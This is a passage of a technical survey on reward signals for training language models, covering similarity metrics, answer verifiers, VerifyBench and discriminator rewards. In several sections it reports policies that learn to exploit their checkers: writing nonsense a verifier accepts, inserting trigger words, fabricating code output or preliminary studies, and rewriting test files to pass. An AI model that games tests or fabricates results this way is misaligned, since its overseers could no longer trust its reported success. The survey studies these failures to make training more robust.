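Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They started with 50,000 prompts from Tulu 3, an open dataset whose references come from both people and language models. They kept the 5,000 prompts on which the policy's outputs had the lowest BLEU. For comparison, they also trained the same policies with the 8-billion-parameter reward model and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the policy imitates the references. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

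| Policy | Before training | GRPO with BLEU | GRPO with reward model | Imitation, one pass | Imitation, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 40.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 32.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 33.2 | 32.1 |

Using BLEU as the reward produced 89% of the reward model's gain on the larger Qwen policy and 61% on the smaller one. On Llama, BLEU slightly outperformed the reward model. GRPO with random rewards barely changed the larger Qwen policy and made the smaller one worse, so the improvement came from BLEU.

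The last two columns make the result less impressive. One pass of imitation takes far fewer training steps than one pass of GRPO. When Chang and colleagues gave imitation the same number of steps, it beat BLEU on both Qwen policies and tied with it on Llama. They note that the two methods are too different for any comparison to be completely fair. Still, a developer who has good references could get about the same benefit by training on them directly. The case for choosing BLEU over the reward model is stronger, because the reward model needed a large set of human or model preferences and took up to 48 times as long to score an output.

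The training results depended on the choice of prompts and references. In runs with 1,000 prompts on the larger Qwen policy, the hardest prompts gave an average score of 45.3, random ones 40.7 and the easiest 33.4, which was slightly below the untrained policy. On the hardest prompts, replacing the original references with o4-mini's lowered the average to 42.9. Using Gemini's lowered it to 34.6, barely above the untrained policy. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but outputs were cut off at 512 during training, so the policy often could not avoid the brevity penalty.

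Human judges found the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained policies similar, though the evidence is thin. *BLEUBERI* reports a blind comparison of 120 pairs of outputs, judged by two of its authors. One rated the BLEU policy's output better or tied in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%, so the second judge preferred the reward-model policy's output in 47.5%. An automatic check of factual claims favored the BLEU policy on two of three datasets and found no clear difference on the third.

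This experiment produced a better policy but no ranker. To get a ranker, a developer would still have to train a network to predict BLEU without the reference, as Lee and colleagues did for translation.

### A trained comparison between answer and reference

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the formula with PrefBERT, a small network with 150 million parameters. Its input is the reference followed by the candidate. The input does not include the prompt, so the reference is the network's only evidence of what the user asked for.

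Li and colleagues trained PrefBERT on 19,000 candidates that already had quality ratings from 1 to 5. They converted each rating s to (s − 1)/4, which lies between 0 and 1, and minimized the squared difference between the network's output and the converted rating. A rating of 4 becomes 0.75, so a prediction of 0.60 has a loss of 0.15² = 0.0225. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss gives the scores a fixed zero point and scale.

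They then trained two small Qwen2.5-Instruct policies with GRPO, using four different rewards. The prompts were open-ended and called for long answers, and some came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5.

| Reward | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
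| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| GRM-llama-3B, a reference-free reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 |

PrefBERT matched a reward model 20 times its size. Training with either ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward made both policies worse, as judged by GPT-4. This seems to contradict Chang and colleagues' success with BLEU and, in a smaller test, BERTScore.

The references may explain the difference, since a policy has little to gain from resembling answers worse than its own. Li and colleagues took theirs from casual Reddit answers, an older OpenAI model and web documents, and their policies already had full instruction tuning. Imitating these references directly also made the policies much worse. GPT-4's rating of the 3B policy fell to 2.59, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to informal and sometimes incorrect references. Chang and colleagues used better references and started from policies with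 little or no instruction tuning. PrefBERT was less vulnerable to poor references because it was trained on quality ratings, so it could learn to give a high score to a candidate that differed from the reference in good ways.

Four of the authors also rated outputs for 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They gave the policy trained with GRM-llama-3B only 2.55 out of 5. Its answers averaged 710 words, against 258 for the PrefBERT policy, and length bias is a common fault of reward models. They rated the PrefBERT policy highest among the 3B policies, but its margin is uncertain. Its reported overall mean of 3.36 is lower than its means for all three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. By the overall means, the ROUGE-L policy was close behind at 3.31 and ahead of the untrained policy at 3.21, contrary to GPT-4's verdict.

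### Candidates as references for one another

If no reference exists, the candidates can stand in for one. This is the idea behind minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method from machine translation. It treats each candidate as a possible correct answer and chooses the one that is most similar to the others on average:

choose the i that maximizes (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ similarity(i, j), summed over all j ≠ i.

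Suppose the similarity between candidates A and B is 0.6, between A and C 0.2, and between B and C 0.3. The averages are 0.40 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.25 for C, so the method returns B. The method needs no training, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. Fifty candidates require 1,225 comparisons if the measure is symmetric.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding estimates how similar a candidate is to what the policy would typically produce, rather than to what a reference writer would typically produce, as the trained rankers described above do. The method works well when the policy's errors are scattered, because candidates with different mistakes have little in common apart from their correct parts. But if most candidates claim that the oven's heat makes dough rise, it will choose one of them over a single correct answer about yeast.

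*BRIDO* (2025) turned the same idea into a training target. It keeps BRIO's method but ranks summaries by how similar they are to the other candidates, with an adjustable weight on similarity to the reference. This is meant to reduce hallucinations, claims the source text does not support. An invented detail is unlikely to appear in several candidates, so a summary that contains one tends to rank lower.

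All these methods favor the measure they use. An output chosen for the highest average BLEU will look better on BLEU than on other measures, because selecting for BLEU rewards its errors as well as its correct scores. The same happens with trained rankers. Lee and colleagues trained one version on BLEU and another on TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a candidate into the reference. Each version did better on the measure it was trained on. The BLEU version scored 31.5 on BLEU and 54.1 on TER, where lower is better, and the TER version scored 30.7 and 53.5.

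The differences were small compared with the gains over no ranking, and Liu and colleagues found the same with ROUGE and BERTScore. They conclude that their improvement did not come from exploiting one metric's weaknesses. But ROUGE and BERTScore compare each summary with the same reference, so this test cannot detect a weakness that both share. Human judgment or a measure that does not depend on the reference would be a safer check.

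### One reference among many good answers

Scoring outputs by their similarity to one reference penalizes good answers that differ from that reference. The choice of reference can also change which system scores best. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) tuned a translation system twice, once against standard references and once against versions that people had paraphrased. The system scored better without back-translation, which creates extra training data by translating text back into the source language, on the standard references, but better with it on the paraphrased ones. A single model also scored better than an ensemble of several on the paraphrased references.

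Human raters who see a reference may also favor outputs that resemble it. Fomicheva and Specia argued in 2016 that raters of translations do this. Ma, Graham and colleagues disputed the analysis in 2017 and found no significant evidence of the bias in their own experiment, so the strength of the effect remains uncertain. If the bias exists, a reward model trained on such ratings will learn it, even if the reference never appears in the model's input. PrefBERT could be affected too, since it was trained on ratings of answers against a reference.

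Using more references gives credit to more good answers, but it doesn't lower the score of a bad answer that closely copies one of them. BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it appears in any reference. Suppose the bread question has a second reference, "dough expands because microbes feed on sugars and release carbon dioxide". The BLEU of the good paraphrase rises from 0 to 0.47, but the wrong answer about heat keeps its score of 0.88 and still ranks first.

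Chang and colleagues found that agreement with users rose as they went from one reference to five, but their test does not separate the number of references from their quality. The set of two came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and the larger sets added o4-mini, then Claude, then Qwen-Max. A single reference from Claude already gave over 72% agreement, so using five gained at most about two points over the best single source. In training, five references gave an average score of 44.2, which was lower than the 45.3 from Tulu 3's single references but higher than the score from each of the single model-written references in the same test. Using several is therefore a reasonable precaution for a developer who doesn't know which source is best.

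Additional references help least in mathematics, because a correct solution can be written in too many ways to list. It is simpler to check the final answer with a verifier and ignore the wording.

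## Checking candidates against a reference answer

When a question has a definite answer, a developer can compare only a candidate's final answer with the reference, labeling the candidate 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The outcome reward model described earlier is trained on these labels, and it then ranks solutions to new problems without a reference.

### School mathematics in 2021

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They created GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, kept about 1,000 for testing and trained on the rest.

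Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on human-written solutions and stopped after two passes through the data. With further passes, the model's single best guess kept improving, but its guesses became too alike, and fewer problems had a correct solution among 100 samples. They then sampled 100 solutions for each training problem at a temperature of 0.7, giving about 750,000 marked solutions, and trained a second model for one pass to predict the marks. They called this second model a verifier, and it would now be called an outcome reward model.

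Training reduces the squared difference between the ranker's prediction at each token and the final mark. Every token of a failed solution has a target of 0, even in correct opening steps, so the ranker must learn how likely a partial solution is to reach the correct answer. A version that predicted only once, at the end, learned faster at first but soon overfitted. All the correct solutions to a training problem share one answer, so a network can reduce its loss by memorizing that answer, which doesn't help on new problems. Cobbe and colleagues think this is why ranking gave no benefit when they had few training problems.

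With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model that ranked 100 of its own solutions slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to a 30-fold increase in model size. At test time, however, generating 100 samples from the small model took roughly 3.4 times as much computation as generating one from the large model, not counting the scoring.

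Accuracy rose with the number of candidates ranked, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wider search eventually finds wrong solutions that the ranker scores highly, which is a general risk of picking the top-scoring candidate. Taking a vote among the answers of several top-ranked solutions improved accuracy. This worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 candidates and about the top 30 of 3,200.

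They also found that a large policy with a small ranker far outperformed a small policy with a large ranker, and they suspected the ranker relied on fairly coarse cues. Coarse cues may stop working when the policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a measurement in which a model judging without a reference rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak policy but only 17% from a stronger one. The model also rejected 49% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

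### Marks that are wrong

Answer matching produces both false positives, which are incorrect solutions that receive a 1, and false negatives, which are correct solutions that receive a 0.

Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some of their solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such cases into types. In one example, the policy finds x = −5 when the correct value is 5, but the question asks for |x|, so the final answer is still correct. In another, a series of confused steps ends with the correct answer, x = 1003, without deriving it. Gupta and Joshi point out that marking such solutions correct is an error only if the developer wants valid reasoning as well as correct answers. A ranker can sometimes do better than its labels, since flawed reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer.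 Cobbe and colleagues show a hand-picked example in which their ranker gave a low score to a solution with a faulty explanation and the right answer.

When nearly all candidates have the right answer, the check can't rank them. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had models explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The program was simple enough that the researchers could compute exactly which facts had determined each decision. A check of the allow-or-block answer alone preferred the less faithful explanation 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on this check, almost every output scored 1, and 137 of 150 training steps gave the policy nothing to learn from. This is an extreme case, because the answer has only two possible values and the policy already got it right.

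Most false negatives occur because a correct answer is written differently from the reference. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based checker rejects 0.028672 because the reference is 448/15625, although the two are equal. In *TinyV* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues had two language models re-examine 226,000 solutions that a widely used checker had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of these rejected solutions correct, and a manual review of 200 of these reversals found one mistake. The most common cause was ordinary language in either the candidate answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

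In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on solutions from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and only 78% on the hardest dataset. The checkers also missed more correct answers from stronger policies. Small choices in the software also affect which answers are accepted. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten but equivalent answers.

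An LLM judge that compares the candidate with the reference is more flexible about form, but it often accepts wrong answers. On 500 mathematics problems, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* reports 52 false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker, compared with 81 false negatives and 168 false positives for an LLM judge. Since not all 500 answers were wrong, the judge accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

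### How false positives change the ranking

Suppose a ranker learns from 200 marked solutions: 100 detailed ones that show every step and 100 short ones that skip steps. A careful reader would find 80 of the detailed solutions sound, but only 70 of the short ones. If the ranker can distinguish solutions only by style, its best score for each style is the share of that style's solutions marked 1.

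Suppose 15 of the 50 unsound solutions reach the right answer by luck, a false positive rate of 30%. If lucky answers are equally common among detailed and short unsound solutions, 6 of the 20 detailed ones and 9 of the 30 short ones receive a 1. But a short solution can hide a guess in a skipped step, so all 15 might be short.

| Marks | Score, detailed | Score, short | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
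| No errors | 0.80 | 0.70 | Detailed |
| 30% false positives, spread evenly | 0.86 | 0.79 | Detailed |
| 30% false positives, all in short solutions | 0.80 | 0.85 | Short |

The overall error rate is the same in the last two rows, but only the concentrated errors change the order. Gupta and Joshi give the general formula for errors that depend only on whether a solution is correct. If q is the true probability that a solution is correct, then

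P(mark = 1) = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × q,

where FPR is the share of incorrect solutions that receive a 1 and FNR is the share of correct solutions that receive a 0. As long as the two rates add up to less than 1, a higher q always gives a higher expected mark. Evenly spread errors therefore shrink the gap between candidates (here from 0.10 to 0.07) without reversing it, although with a smaller gap the ranker needs more data to learn the order. False negatives can reverse it too if they are concentrated. If there are no false positives but the checker rejects 12 of the 80 sound detailed solutions because they end in fractions, their score falls to 0.68, below the short solutions' 0.70.

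False positives also limit systems that can check outputs at deployment, for example by running unit tests that come with a request for code. Suppose half of a policy's programs are correct, and all of the correct programs and 30% of the incorrect ones pass the tests. If the system samples until a program passes, that program is correct with probability 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.15) = 77%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier work showing that drawing more samples does not raise this limit.

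### VerifyBench

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests systems that judge an output when given a reference answer. The researchers collected problems in mathematics, logic and general reasoning from 41 sources and sorted them into four answer types: numbers, expressions, multiple choice and short text. They sampled 2,000 problems of each type and had 22 language models answer all 8,000. A language model marked the answers provisionally, at least two people checked four answers per problem, and another annotator settled disagreements. The final benchmark has 1,000 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, so guessing scores 50%.

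For the hard subset, 18 models generated about 1.45 million solutions, and five strong LLM judges marked them. People then labeled a sample of 2,000 solutions on which the judges had split three to two. The final subset contains 1,000 of these, 291 correct and 709 incorrect.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is accuracy on the standard set when the judge doesn't receive the reference.

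| Judge | Standard | Hard | Standard, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 67.0 | 76.0 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9 | 87.9 | – |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained for this task) | 92.6 | 87.9 | – |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 72.6 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 71.8 | 78.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3 | 54.7 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 51.5 | 62.1 |

A judge that rejected everything would score 70.9% on the hard subset, so GPT-4o's 72.6% is a weak result. The scores of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B there also need caution, because both were among the five judges whose disagreements defined the subset. At most three of the five could be right about any item, so the selection limited the five judges' average score to around 60%. The rule-based checker scored 85.6% on numbers but close to chance on multiple choice and short text, which largely explains its low score on the standard set.

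Most judges scored 5 to 19 points lower without the reference. Qwen3-32B still did much better than chance, presumably because it could solve many of the problems itself. The loss is larger for ordinary reward models, which never receive a reference. Yan and colleagues had several of them choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem. Four general-purpose reward models chose correctly 62% to 70% of the time, and two specialized ones 76% and 78%. The general-purpose model with the best RewardBench score, 93.3%, chose correctly only 63.5% of the time, so skill at ranking chatbot answers is evidently a poor predictor of whether a model can pick the correct solution.

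### Training a policy against a verifier

When a verifier marks a fixed set of solutions once, it makes only the errors that those solutions happen to trigger. If its marks are used as rewards in reinforcement learning, the policy can learn to trigger errors more often.

Huang and colleagues observed this with verifiers that could see the reference answer. They applied a rule-based checker first and consulted a small language model only when the rules rejected an answer. With an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, the policy's average score on mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 for the rules alone. They then fine-tuned the small model on verification, which raised the share of correct answers it recognized from 49% to 62% and made the answers it accepted more likely to be correct. But after about 450 training iterations, the rewards from the fine-tuned verifier rose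 sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same outputs did not. The policy had learned to write meaningless text that the verifier accepted. The policy's accuracy later collapsed, and even its best checkpoint reached only 55.6.

In a separate test, the untrained model also accepted more than a fifth of several kinds of nonsense answer. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find such answers. A verifier that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first resisted nearly all the same attacks. When they trained a policy against this verifier, the rewards it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text can steer a verifier's reasoning before it reaches a verdict.

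Yan and colleagues found more support for accuracy tests. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with five different verifiers, and those with higher VerifyBench scores generally produced larger gains. Both results can be true because a very inaccurate verifier gives poor rewards from the start, while an accurate one can still have a rare weakness that shows up only in a long training run.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding specific faults to a perfect arithmetic checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did rejecting correct answers written in a particular format. False positives that the policy could trigger did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, the policy soon produced near misses that almost all passed, and learning stalled. When it accepted any output containing "Certainly",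 the policy learned to open with that word but still got most of the arithmetic right. When the accepted word was "python", the policy learned to write code and make up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker.

These outcomes depended on how often the policy already produced the trigger, how much reward it gained by doing so, and whether producing the trigger interfered with solving the problem. The false positive rate at the start of training did not predict them. A measurement on a fixed set of outputs can miss all three factors, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

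### Tasks without a definite answer

Yan and colleagues left proofs and open-ended questions out of VerifyBench. A proof has no final answer to match, because the question already states what must be proved. An open-ended question, such as why bread rises, has no final answer to match either. Answer matching can also fail when a question does have a final answer. On general-science questions with short answers, the rule-based checker that Huang and colleagues used recognized only 47% of correct answers.

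RLPR, a method that Gupta and Joshi review, extends this approach by keeping the reference but dropping the checker. After the policy writes its reasoning, RLPR measures the probability the policy assigns to each token of the reference answer and uses the average as the reward. On general questions, this reward scored a correct output above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model-based verifier and 61% for rules. Like similarity scores, it still gives too little credit to correct paraphrases.

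If a problem has a definite answer but nobody knows it, the policy's most common answer can stand in for the reference. In one experiment in the survey, only 37% of these stand-in answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the marks given to candidates were correct, because a wrong candidate seldom matches a wrong majority answer. Training on these marks can help on small sets of problems. In longer training on large sets, the policy becomes more confident in its existing answers, including the wrong ones, and its accuracy eventually collapses.

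For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly replace the reference answer with a rubric and an LLM judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, then rescored the outputs with a panel of other models. Under the weak judge, rewards rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. Under the stronger judge, the rewards stayed close to the panel's scores. But according to Gupta and Joshi, judges comparing the answers without the rubric still preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The stronger judge applied the rubric accurately, but the rubric left out much of what made an answer good.

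## Learning a reward by telling reference examples from generated ones

A developer who has thousands of good answers to open-ended questions, but can't write a rubric for what makes them good, can use them to train a discriminator. This is a classifier that separates the reference answers from the policy's own candidates. The reward for an output is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it is a reference. This method requires no rankings, scores or answer checks, but it assumes that whatever distinguishes the references from the candidates is also what makes an output good.

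The approach is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behavior instead of starting with a reward and searching for good behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described algorithms for it in 2000. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon trained a policy and a discriminator against each other, rewarding the policy for behavior that the discriminator misclassified as the expert's. Within a few years, researchers applied the idea to small language models, and since 2025 several groups have applied it to larger models that reason before answering.

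### The best possible discriminator

Suppose that, for one prompt, reference writers produce output y with probability p_ref(y) and the policy produces it with probability π(y). The training set contains equal numbers of references and candidates. If the discriminator gives y a probability D(y) of being a reference, then y contributes

p_ref(y) × log D(y) + π(y) × log(1 − D(y))

to the quantity that training maximizes. The references push D(y) up and the candidates push it down. The two balance where the derivative with respect to D(y) is zero, which happens when p_ref(y) / D(y) = π(y) / (1 − D(y)). Solving for D(y) gives the optimal discriminator:

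D(y) = p_ref(y) / (p_ref(y) + π(y)).

Reference writers might give two answers to the question about bread, A and B, with probability 0.02 each, while the policy gives A with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.08. The optimal discriminator then scores A at 0.02 / 0.03 = 0.67 and B at 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20. Nothing in the references suggests that A is better, and B scores lower only because the policy writes it four times as often as the reference writers do. Best-of-n would choose A even if B were the clearest explanation of yeast that the policy can produce.

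This penalty makes sense for training a policy. The odds that B is a reference are 0.02 to 0.08, or 0.25. The ideal solution to training with a KL penalty multiplies the starting policy's probability of each output by exp(score / β). If the score is the logarithm of the odds and β is 1, the new probability of B is 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02, which is its frequency among the references. The same holds for every other output, so the trained policy produces each output as often as the reference writers do.

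Once the policy matches the reference distribution, p_ref(y) and π(y) are equal for every y, so the optimal discriminator gives every output a score of 0.5 and can no longer rank them. A discriminator's score is therefore a correction to one policy at one point in its training, and an output's score can change even when its quality has not.

The formula works better when a prompt has only one right answer and every reference gives it. A wrong answer then has p_ref(y) = 0 and scores 0, however often the policy writes it. The right answer has p_ref(y) = 1 and scores 1 / (1 + π(y)), which is at least 0.5. On such prompts, a sufficiently capable discriminator that learns to recognize references also learns to recognize correct answers.

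### RAL on tasks with checkable answers

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a discriminator can completely replace a verifier. Its method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), uses separate Qwen3 language models for the policy and the discriminator, so the discriminator can be larger.

At each step, the policy generates several candidates per prompt, each with reasoning followed by an answer. The discriminator receives the prompt and the answer but not the reasoning, and predicts a single token, A for "reference" or B for "generated". The probability it assigns to A is the candidate's reward, and the policy trains on these rewards using GRPO with a KL penalty. The discriminator then trains on the new candidates and the references for the same prompts. Candidates in the wrong format receive a reward of zero, and the discriminator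 never trains on them.

If the discriminator improves much faster than the policy, it can give every candidate a score near zero, which leaves the policy with little to learn from. Bou and colleagues therefore added an update gate. After a warm-up period, the gate skips the discriminator's update whenever a moving average of its classification accuracy is above a threshold of 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. It can skip at most 20 updates in a row for multiplication and 50 for the others, so that the discriminator doesn't fall too far behind the policy.

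They began with three tasks that have verifiers, but used the verifiers only to measure the results of RAL. In the first task, the policy multiplies two four-digit numbers. In Countdown-Code, it combines three or four given numbers to reach a target and writes the expression into a small Python file. In the chemistry task, it reads a molecule in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure, and works out the molecular formula. The table gives accuracy in percent for multiplication and chemistry. For Countdown-Code, it gives the average reward, and a readable submission that fails earns 20 points out of 100.

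| Training method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| Verifier and discriminator | 92.5 | 85.4 | 77.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| RAL, discriminator the size of the policy | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| RAL, larger discriminator | 94.9 | 87.8 | 81.6 |

With a large enough discriminator, RAL matched the verifier on multiplication and Countdown-Code, where its small leads were within the margin of error. On chemistry it beat the verifier by almost 14 points. Bou and colleagues suggest this is because a verifier gives every wrong answer the same score. If all the candidates for a prompt are wrong, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, whereas a discriminator may still score a nearly correct answer above one that is far off. The discriminator's scores did tend to be higher for answers closer to correct, and this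 correlation was stronger for larger discriminators.

But supervised fine-tuning on the same references did far better than either on chemistry, scoring 94.5%. The discriminator's advantage over imitation therefore depends on the task. Fine-tuning failed at multiplication because the references contain only final answers, so the model had to write an eight-digit product without intermediate steps. Bou and colleagues think explicit reasoning may matter less for the chemistry task. A developer with references for such a task should try imitation first, since it also takes much less compute.

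Several features of the comparison favor RAL. It trained for longer than the verifier baselines, and the table reports the best result from regular tests on held-out problems, so RAL had more chances to get a high score. Its best discriminators were also 4 to 19 times as large as the policies. More importantly, the discriminator's prompts for two of the tasks described what makes an answer correct. The multiplication prompt described the references as exact products, and the Countdown-Code prompt listed the rules for a valid solution. The discriminator still had to apply these criteria, but it did not have to infer them from the references. The chemistry prompt had no such description, so the chemistry task is the fairest test of learning from references alone.

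### Research abstracts and grant proposals

Bou and colleagues next trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to write scientific abstracts, a task with no verifier. They prompted it for "a scientifically plausible research paper abstract" without naming a field, and used 5,000 medical and biomedical abstracts as references. With RAL, nearly all of the policy's abstracts became biomedical. Their diversity fell at first, then returned to about its original level.

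For comparison, they trained the same policy against a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge received a real and a generated abstract side by side and labeled one as real. Its prompt specified that the real abstracts were biomedical. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end of training 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a topic outside the target field.

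This collapse shows that training against a fixed judge can fail badly, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the judge. Unlike RAL's discriminator, Haiku had never trained on the references, and it gave each pair a reward of 0 or 1 rather than giving each abstract a probability. A frozen copy of the discriminator would have been a cleaner test.

One experiment used grant proposals to the U.S. National Institutes of Health. The policy, Qwen3-32B, wrote an abstract from the title of a real proposal, and the discriminator was a 235-billion-parameter model. People who held or were pursuing a biomedical PhD then saw a real and a generated abstract with the same title and tried to pick the generated one. Five LLM judges did the same. The fooling rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the evaluator chose wrongly, so 50% means the evaluator could not tell the two apart.

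| Source of the generated abstract | Human experts | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B after RAL | 55% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B before RAL | 44% | at most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

RAL clearly made the abstracts harder for LLM judges to identify as generated. The evidence from the human experts is weaker, because the 55% fooling rate has a margin of error of 9 points and the untrained policy had already fooled them 44% of the time. The untrained policy also had a higher fooling rate than three much stronger models, which suggests that the test has little to do with the quality of the science.

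One generated abstract, about a treatment for acute kidney injury, reports preliminary studies in which the treatment worked better in mice than a leading drug candidate. The policy had invented these studies. Real proposals often report preliminary results, so a discriminator will tend to reward abstracts that claim to have some, and it cannot check the claim. This abstract fooled all five LLM judges and most of the human experts. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the policy and the discriminator in future work.

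### What RARO and VARL add to the references

Two related methods differ from RAL mainly in the supervision they need and the input to the discriminator. Like RAL, RARO (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025, *Escaping the Verifier*) needs only expert answers. VARL (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026, *Right in the Right Way*) needs both references and a verifier.

Cai and colleagues derive their method from inverse reinforcement learning. They look for the reward under which a policy trained with a KL penalty would be most likely to write the expert answers. Each gradient step on the reward raises the scores of expert answers and lowers the scores of the policy's current answers, much as training a discriminator does.

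The discriminator, called a critic, at first classified one answer at a time. This became unstable as the policy approached the experts' level, because the critic could only guess, which added noise to the policy's rewards. In the final version, the critic compares an expert answer with a policy answer to the same question and either picks which is the expert's or chooses a tie. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct pick and a smaller reward for a tie. If the tie reward is 0.55, for example, the critic earns more on average by choosing a tie whenever its chance of picking correctly is below 55%. The policy receives 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer as the expert's, and a fraction of that for a tie.

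On a version of Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with RARO reached 54.4% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for training with a verifier and 40.7% for supervised fine-tuning. RARO was further behind the verifier on DeepMath, a collection of harder mathematics problems. There, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 57.5% with RARO, 66.2% with the verifier and 42.3% with fine-tuning, slightly below the untrained policy's 44.2%. On poetry, where no verifier exists, GPT-5 preferred the RARO policy's poem to the expert's poem 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for fine-tuning.

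VARL multiplies the discriminator's probability by the verifier's score of 0 or 1. A wrong answer gets no reward, however much it resembles a reference, so the discriminator affects only the choice between correct answers. Damani and colleagues use the probability rather than the log-odds because log-odds are unbounded, and extreme values can make training unstable. Both rank outputs in the same order.

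In one experiment, the policy had to fix bugs in Python programs, with human-written fixes as references. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training with the verifier alone. But the policy trained only with the verifier tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions in its prompt not to, while the VARL policy made small edits like those in the references.

When Damani and colleagues removed the verifier and kept the discriminator, the edits stayed small but accuracy did not improve. They conclude that a discriminator can easily learn the size of an edit, which is visible in every example, but struggles to learn whether the edited program works. The discriminator alone also did not improve accuracy much on Countdown-Code, where RAL later succeeded. RAL may have done better because its discriminators were larger and because its prompt included the rules and reduced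 each submission to the expression and a note of whether the policy had changed the accompanying test file.

Penalizing overproduced outputs helped in their experiment on stories. The policy trained only on an LLM judge's preferences gave more than half of its stories an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human-written stories. Under the formula above, a discriminator that used only tone would score an ominous story at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50) = 0.17 and any other story at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.50) = 0.64. These scores would push the policy toward more varied stories, but they would also penalize every good ominous story, which is harmful if the score is meant to choose the best one.

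The discriminator can also counteract errors in the verifier. In Damani and colleagues' version of Countdown-Code, the policy could pass by rewriting the test file instead of solving the problem. When trained with the verifier alone, the policy did this in more than 96% of outputs, even with a KL penalty. With VARL, it did so in only 1%. Cheating briefly increased early in VARL's training and then fell, probably because it had become common enough for the discriminator to use it to identify the policy's outputs. VARL reduced cheating even though about 10% of the references also contained it.

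### Separating sources and ranking one policy's outputs

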